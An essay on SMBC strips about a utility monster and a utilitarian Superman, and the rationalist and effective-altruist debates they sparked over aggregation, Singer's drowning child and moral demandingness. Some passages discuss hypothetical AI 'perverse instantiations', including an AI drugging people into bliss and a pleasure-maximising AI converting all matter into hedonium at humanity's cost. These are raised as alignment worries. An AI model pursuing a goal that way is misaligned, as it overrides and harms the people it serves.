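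The commenter wedrifid said that Yudkowsky cared about people's preferences and not just their pleasure, and would think that kind of happiness bad even for Felix. This defends Yudkowsky against Thomas's charge, but it doesn't rule out utility monsters, because someone could have extraordinarily strong preferences for pyramids or anything else.

FAWS proposed normalising utilities, which means putting everybody on the same scale before adding them up. The obvious method scores each person's worst outcome 0 and their best 1. If the range is 0 to 10 units for an ordinary person and 0 to 8,010 for Felix, then enslaving the 1,000 others lowers their scores by half a point each, or 500 points in total, and raises Felix's by just under 1. FAWS also identified the method's flaw, which is that people with a terror of spiders would get less cake, even if they liked cake as much as everyone else. Suppose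 that cake is worth 10 units to two people. One has a range of 100 units, so cake scores 0.1. The other has a range of 200 because of a terror of spiders, so cake scores 0.05 and the first person gets it. FAWS reasonably preferred this flaw to utility monsters, but a ceiling on happiness seems better still, since it stops Felix without penalising anyone for a phobia.

A later commenter suggested optimising the worst case, which is the minimum-happiness rule from the table. Under that rule, the monster would be someone who is always the most miserable person alive and who gains a tiny amount from each extra resource. That person would be entitled to nearly everything until the others were almost as miserable.

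Readers in the thread also discussed actual pyramids. Thomas asked whether the pleasure of tourists could justify the pain of the slaves who built a monument. Someone estimated that Egypt's pyramids had received 6.45 billion visits over 2,150 years and had 6.9 million builders, or about 935 visits per builder. Another reader assumed exponential growth in tourism and got about 1 billion visits, or about 145 per builder. Answering Thomas's question would also require a way to weigh the pleasure of a holiday against the pain of years of hauling stone. Several readers pointed out that the builders were probably paid.

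### Later writing on the same problem

Later uses of the Felix strip are hard to find on Scott Alexander's blogs, on Reddit or in AI papers, but discussion of the problem behind it has continued. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) discusses "perverse instantiations", in which an AI achieves its stated goal in a way its designers would hate. It attributes these partly to utility functions that depend only on how people will feel afterwards, and not on how they feel about the plan now. That explanation fits an AI that drugs everyone into bliss, but it fits Felix less well, because the workers stay miserable and the AI already counts their misery in full. Counting their objections as well would help only if those objections outweighed Felix's joy.

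One commenter in the 2012 thread hoped that if there is a universal moral truth, an AI could discover it, as it might discover mathematics, and would arrive at a "very agreeable" code. Otherwise, the commenter thought, any Friendly AI would be a straitjacket, and at worst would enforce something like the scenario in the comic. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that the code would be agreeable. If the moral truth were that pleasure should be maximised, and the AI acted on it, it would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as possible into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so we would all die.

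The paper quotes a proposal from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to leave humanity one galaxy and convert the rest into hedonium. A strict maximiser would refuse, since converting that last galaxy would still be an improvement. Another reader showed that the other half of the commenter's dilemma was too pessimistic by describing an AI that stops comets and hostile aliens and otherwise stays out of the way.

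Hedonium also makes Felix less far-fetched. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought nobody could imagine a being a million times as happy as a very well-off person. Carl Shulman and Bostrom argued in 2021 that digital minds might get much more happiness than humans from the same resources, for instance by running faster. ArisKatsaris had already worried about an AI that creates a superintelligence and makes it super-happy at humanity's expense.

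Thomas's suspicion that people cannot accept just some of these conclusions reappeared in the EA Forum post *The train to crazy town*. The post discusses the writer Sam Atis, who accepts several unpleasant implications of utilitarianism but rejects a gamble from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. A button has a 51% chance of creating a new world and doubling all the utility in existence, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press multiplies expected utility by 1.02, so a strict maximiser keeps pressing, and after ten presses the chance that anything is left is about 0.1%. Someone who avoids the Felix problem by assuming a ceiling on each person's happiness still needs another reason not to press the button, because the new world can contain new people.

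Weinersmith returned to total happiness in a later strip, transcribed on SMBC Wiki, about Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that a trillion slightly happy people might be better than a thousand blissful ones. If the slightly happy people have 1 unit of happiness each and the blissful have a million, the trillion have a thousand times the total happiness but a millionth of the average. A character calls the puzzle dumb, because a trillion people would have the science to make themselves blissful almost at once, and a thousand could not maintain modern medicine or a food supply. LessWrong readers responded to the Felix strip in much the same way when they asked why the AI did not clone or drug anybody. Both practical answers are fun and probably correct, but they don't settle the moral question, since Parfit was asking which population would be better if each stayed as described.

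## The Superman strip and effective altruism

In the strip of 13 July 2011, #2305, Superman gives up nearly everything for everyone else, whereas Felix raised the question of how much everyone else should give up for one man. Superman starts out fighting criminals, then learns that he would do far more good by turning a crank to generate power. He can hardly argue, because "every second of quibbling is another dead baby". The work wears him down, but it makes the world rich. After that nobody needs him, and he struggles to find a job before ending up at a museum.

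The strip raises the question of how much morality demands of someone able to help. A week after it ran, *Enhanced Consequentialism*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics, described Superman as "trapped in a spiral of consequentialist logic". Consequentialism is the view that the right action is whichever has the best consequences, and utilitarianism is its best-known form. Superman can't plead, as most people can, that his own choices make little difference. The post added that letting him count his own interests for a little more than other people's would not help much, because too many lives are at stake.

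A rough calculation supports this. If each second at the crank saves one life, Superman fails to save 86,400 people by taking a day off. Suppose, generously, that the day off is worth a thousandth of a life to him. He could justify it only by counting his own interests 86.4 million times as heavily as a stranger's. Someone who earns $200 a day and can save a life for $2,300, roughly what the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2013, gives up about 0.087 of a life by taking a day off. If the day off is worth the same to this person, a weight of 87 would justify it. Most people wouldn't admit to a weight that high, but it is about a millionth of what Superman needs. Practical Ethics argued that the gap would narrow because the rest of us "may soon become much more like Superman".

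### The drowning child

The strip came up on LessWrong in June 2013, in the comments on a post about Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work did a lot to inspire effective altruism. Singer's best-known argument dates from 1972. In Neri's retelling, in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, you are walking past a shallow pond and see a small child drowning. You can wade in safely, but you will ruin your new shoes. Nearly everyone thinks you should save the child. Singer argued that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, and that this principle also requires well-off people to give to the distant poor.

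JonahS (2013), in *Some reservations about Singer's child-in-the-pond argument*, objected that saving a life costs far more than a pair of shoes. He guessed that the average American owns no shoes worth more than $200, while GiveWell's estimate for its top charity, which distributes bed nets against malaria, was just under $2,300 per life saved. The true cost was probably higher, because a charity that ranks first among many uncertain estimates likely owes some of its lead to error. JonahS quoted a reader of GiveWell's blog who had calculated that $2,300 was 343 hours' take-home pay at the American minimum wage, or about two months of full-time work. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran GiveWell, had replied that the argument never needed such precision, because rich people can clearly help poor people a lot by giving up a little.

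Two of the most popular comments focused more on repetition than on price. kalium wrote that someone who ruins a suit at the pond can go home and feel good, but that accepting a duty to strangers leaves "nowhere I can stop and still feel decent". Said Achmiz imagined finding another child in the pond every day, eventually getting angry with whoever kept letting children play there, complaining to the city, and taking another route to work.

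Philosophers have raised the same objection. Timmerman's *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* describes a woman, Lisa, who comes across drowning children every day and loses money each time she stops to save one. Timmerman thinks it is sometimes permissible for her to let one drown. In another LessWrong thread, *Ought we to be doing more than we are*, a reader guessed that Singer would just say Lisa must keep saving them. Someone else objected that an intuition about one child and one suit doesn't automatically extend to a whole way of life.

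Richard Kennaway responded to JonahS's post by refusing the duty altogether. He granted that Singer argued well but found himself unmoved, and wrote, "I will not make of myself a slave to an ethical system." As warnings, he cited George Price, a population geneticist who gave his possessions away to homeless people and killed himself in 1975, and the Superman of the SMBC strip.

### Would Superman take the deal?

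The commenter gjm answered that Superman's sacrifice had brought about "a glorious future of peace and plenty for all", which was not so bad "if you find fictional evidence compelling". Kennaway replied that Superman is treated in the strip like a generator, which is run for years with as few stops as possible and then scrapped. He wrote that any reasoning that concludes we should treat ourselves like that is broken, even if he could not say where. gjm thought even Superman might prefer being miserable in a world of peace and prosperity to being happy in one full of war and disease.

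Superman might well prefer that, but it doesn't follow that he has to do it. Someone who chooses to be used up for the sake of others is being very generous, and people usually think generosity goes beyond duty. Kennaway's machine comparison is a reason to deny that anyone could demand the sacrifice, and gjm's reply only shows that it would be worth making. A strict consequentialist would say that a sacrifice worth making is one that can be demanded, which is the view Kennaway was rejecting.

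He was less convincing when he denied using the strip as evidence and called it an illustration of an imaginary situation. That would be a legitimate use, since Singer's pond is also imaginary, but he had listed Superman alongside Price, whose ruin was real, as examples of where an ethical system leads people. As an illustration, the strip also fits gjm's argument better, because Weinersmith drew a world in which the sacrifice works.

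Kennaway also complained that the choice was too narrow, since a happy Superman and billions of happy people would be better than either alternative, and argued that "some hypotheticals should be fought". For example, a genius could invent fusion engines while Superman did the heavy lifting. A1987dM compared this to answering a question about a runaway train by imagining that everyone gets off and the train derails harmlessly, which defeats the purpose of the hypothetical. CCC pointed out that Superman was a brilliant inventor in the original comics and built robot doubles of himself, so he would not have needed the genius.

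It is reasonable to look for a third option before giving away money. Kennaway thought that bed nets needed a larger strategy behind them, and Said Achmiz had said much the same. But gjm did not see why this should excuse anyone from doing something concrete in the meantime, and Kennaway had no real answer. He did say that he was "not willing to level the peaks of civilisation to fill in the troughs", but that is a view about what matters and doesn't depend on Superman.

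Viliam_Bur asked why Superman had to work at all after saving the planet, since he could retire if one person in a few thousand gave him 0.1% of their income. With 7 billion people, one in 5,000 is 1.4 million donors, and 0.1% of their incomes would total about 1,400 average incomes, easily enough to retire on. Viliam_Bur concluded that the sad thing about the strip was that humanity failed to cooperate with Superman after he had cooperated with it.

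That seems the best reading of the ending, and it makes the strip an odd warning against endless duty, because Superman's duty does end. Said Achmiz had asked for "a way to fix the problem forever", and a crank that makes the whole world rich is about as close to that as anyone could hope for. Things go wrong because nobody looks after Superman when he has finished.

The votes suggest that readers shared Kennaway's worry about duty without end but disagreed with his example. His four comments scored between −2 and 3 points, while gjm's four replies scored between 9 and 15. Comments by kalium and Said Achmiz about that worry scored 40 and 35. Only a few dozen voters could have produced all these scores. The discussion then turned to how fast Superman could type. CCC calculated that an ordinary keyboard connection would limit him to about 84 words per second, so a thousand-word newspaper article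 would take him 12 seconds.

Even a strict consequentialist has some reason to let Superman rest. On LessWrong, Pablo told kalium that living under constant moral pressure is unlikely to make anyone most effective, and recommended setting a budget in advance that includes some money to spend freely. In a blogger's sequel to the strip, *The problem with Superman*, years as a "transitional power source" have left Superman bitter or slightly insane. He invents a supervillain called Namrepus, plays him in reversed colours, and threatens to destroy the Earth. One day off in a hundred would lose no output overall if it made Superman about 1% more productive on the other 99, and it would help guard against Namrepus at little loss. But this argument justifies only as much rest as keeps him turning the crank, so it would not satisfy Kennaway.

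### Superheroes in the classroom

Effective altruists have also used Superman to teach. In a post on the EA Forum, a lecturer at a large American state university described a class on the psychology of effective altruism. Some students struggled with abstract ideas such as scope sensitivity, which means caring about a problem in proportion to its size. But they all loved superhero films, so the lecturer asked how they would use Superman's powers for 24 hours if they wanted to do the most good.

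Many students began by proposing to kill whichever foreign leader was in the news. Others replied that assassinations create martyrs and provoke retaliation. Some wanted Superman to rescue people in trouble, as he does in the comics, which led the class to ask whether he could save more people by delivering medicine or digging canals. When someone suggested destroying the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, students often saw that doing so without warning could be very dangerous. The vegans in the class sometimes wanted him to end factory farming. The lecturer's impression, a plausible one, was that students often came away thinking it was much harder to do good than they had expected.

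SMBC came up only in a reader's comment, which linked to the 2011 strip as having "a similar premise". The premise is similar, but the time limit removes the hardest part, since any decent person could turn a crank for a day. The students had to work out the best use of Superman's time, whereas in the strip the answer is already known and we see what he gives up to keep going for years. The strip would probably be more useful to a teacher who wanted to discuss Singer.

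### The Crank Problem

Someone then recommended a short story to anyone who had liked the strip, calling it a "much more thoughtful and elaborate exploration of the same question". This was apparently Alexander Wales's "A Common Sense Guide to Doing the Most Good", an unfinished Superman fan fiction that he published under a pseudonym. In the story, Superman sells his time in five-minute blocks and gives the money to charity. He no longer sleeps, so each day has 288 blocks, and he sets aside ten for administration. The rest rarely sell for less than a million dollars each and bring in just over $100 billion a year. A staff of two hundred, including ethicists and accountants, plans his time to the second, and he has stopped talking to people.

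Selling his time helps Superman find out what he is most useful for, a problem that Weinersmith's Superman doesn't face. The bids show what people with money will pay for, and the charity can then spend the proceeds on people without any. Long before the money ran out, though, the charity would run short of cheap opportunities and have to pay much more for each further life. At $2,300 a life, $100 billion would be enough to save about 43 million people a year, but Singer's 2009 figure for children dying each year of avoidable causes linked to poverty was nearly 10 million.

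In *I want my life to flash before your eyes*, on the community site MetaFilter, brainwane (2022) wrote that Wales's story addresses "the Crank Problem". The name suggests that Wales had the strip in mind, but neither brainwane nor the people who recommended the story on the EA Forum mentioned that it credits SMBC. Other people had also thought of using Superman as a power station. Washington Free Beacon's *Superheroes as Liberal Tools* (2013) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias describing him as "the world's greatest solar power cell". A crank in a later story is therefore only weak evidence of the strip's influence.

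Wales criticised effective altruism more harshly than the strip did. In his story, the villain Lex Luthor gets himself hired as Superman's psychiatrist and gains control of him, which he could not have done without the organisation built to make Superman effective. An EA Forum user suggested the story for a contest to find fiction that might interest people in effective altruism. Another user advised against it, expecting readers to conclude that effective altruism was especially easy to hijack, when any powerful organisation might be. A third user was happy for the warning to spread.

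### Did SMBC bring anyone in?

There is some evidence that fiction can make people more sympathetic to these ideas. brainwane had mostly heard "ugly and inhumane" things about effective altruism, and found Wales's story and another one closer to their own values. But several people who replied remained hostile, and one called the movement a pipeline to far-right politics. In LessWrong's early surveys, many readers reported that Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had brought them to the site.

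Comparable first-hand accounts for SMBC are hard to find, but that isn't strong evidence that there were no such readers. A strip could easily make an idea familiar without getting credit for it. Someone who first read about utility monsters in a webcomic at sixteen and joined an effective altruism group at twenty would probably credit the friend who invited them when answering a survey.

The strips do seem memorable. *That's WHY He's Superman* (Ipsifendus, 2024), a MetaFilter post from January 2024, linked to a video about why Superman should bother to rescue cats. One reader answered a critic of the cat rescues by saying that Superman is not "Utilitarian Maximizer Man", and that otherwise "you'd just end up with that SMBC strip". Fifty-one people marked the comment as a favourite, and another reader said the video had immediately brought to mind a comic about a maximally efficient Superman.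 So more than twelve years after the strip appeared, people outside the rationalist and EA forums could use it as shorthand. It had spread the idea of a utilitarian Superman, but they were using it to reject that idea.

Most of the evidence from LessWrong shows shared taste among people already on the site. One reader wrote "SMBC rocks" under dclayh's post, and others traded recommendations for other webcomics. Their few reports about outsiders were discouraging. One reader's friend had shared the hostile-robot strip as a reason not to worry about the singularity, and a reader in *SMBC discusses the singularity* doubted that newcomers would even understand the strip about wrenches. The Superman strip is easier to follow because most people know who Superman is and don't need to have read Singer to understand it.

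Weinersmith's clearest direct contact with effective altruism was the 80,000 Hours interview about *A City on Mars*. The invitation is better evidence of effective altruists' interest in him than of his agreement with them. Some of them care about the subject because they see settlements on other planets as a backup for humanity. In a comment on the EA Forum post about teaching, one reader wondered whether Superman could build such a colony on Mars by himself. He could carry the cargo, but that would do little to settle whether people can safely have children in Martian gravity. In their book, the Weinersmiths argue that a settlement able to survive without Earth is a very long way off, and that a race to claim territory in space could make war more likely.
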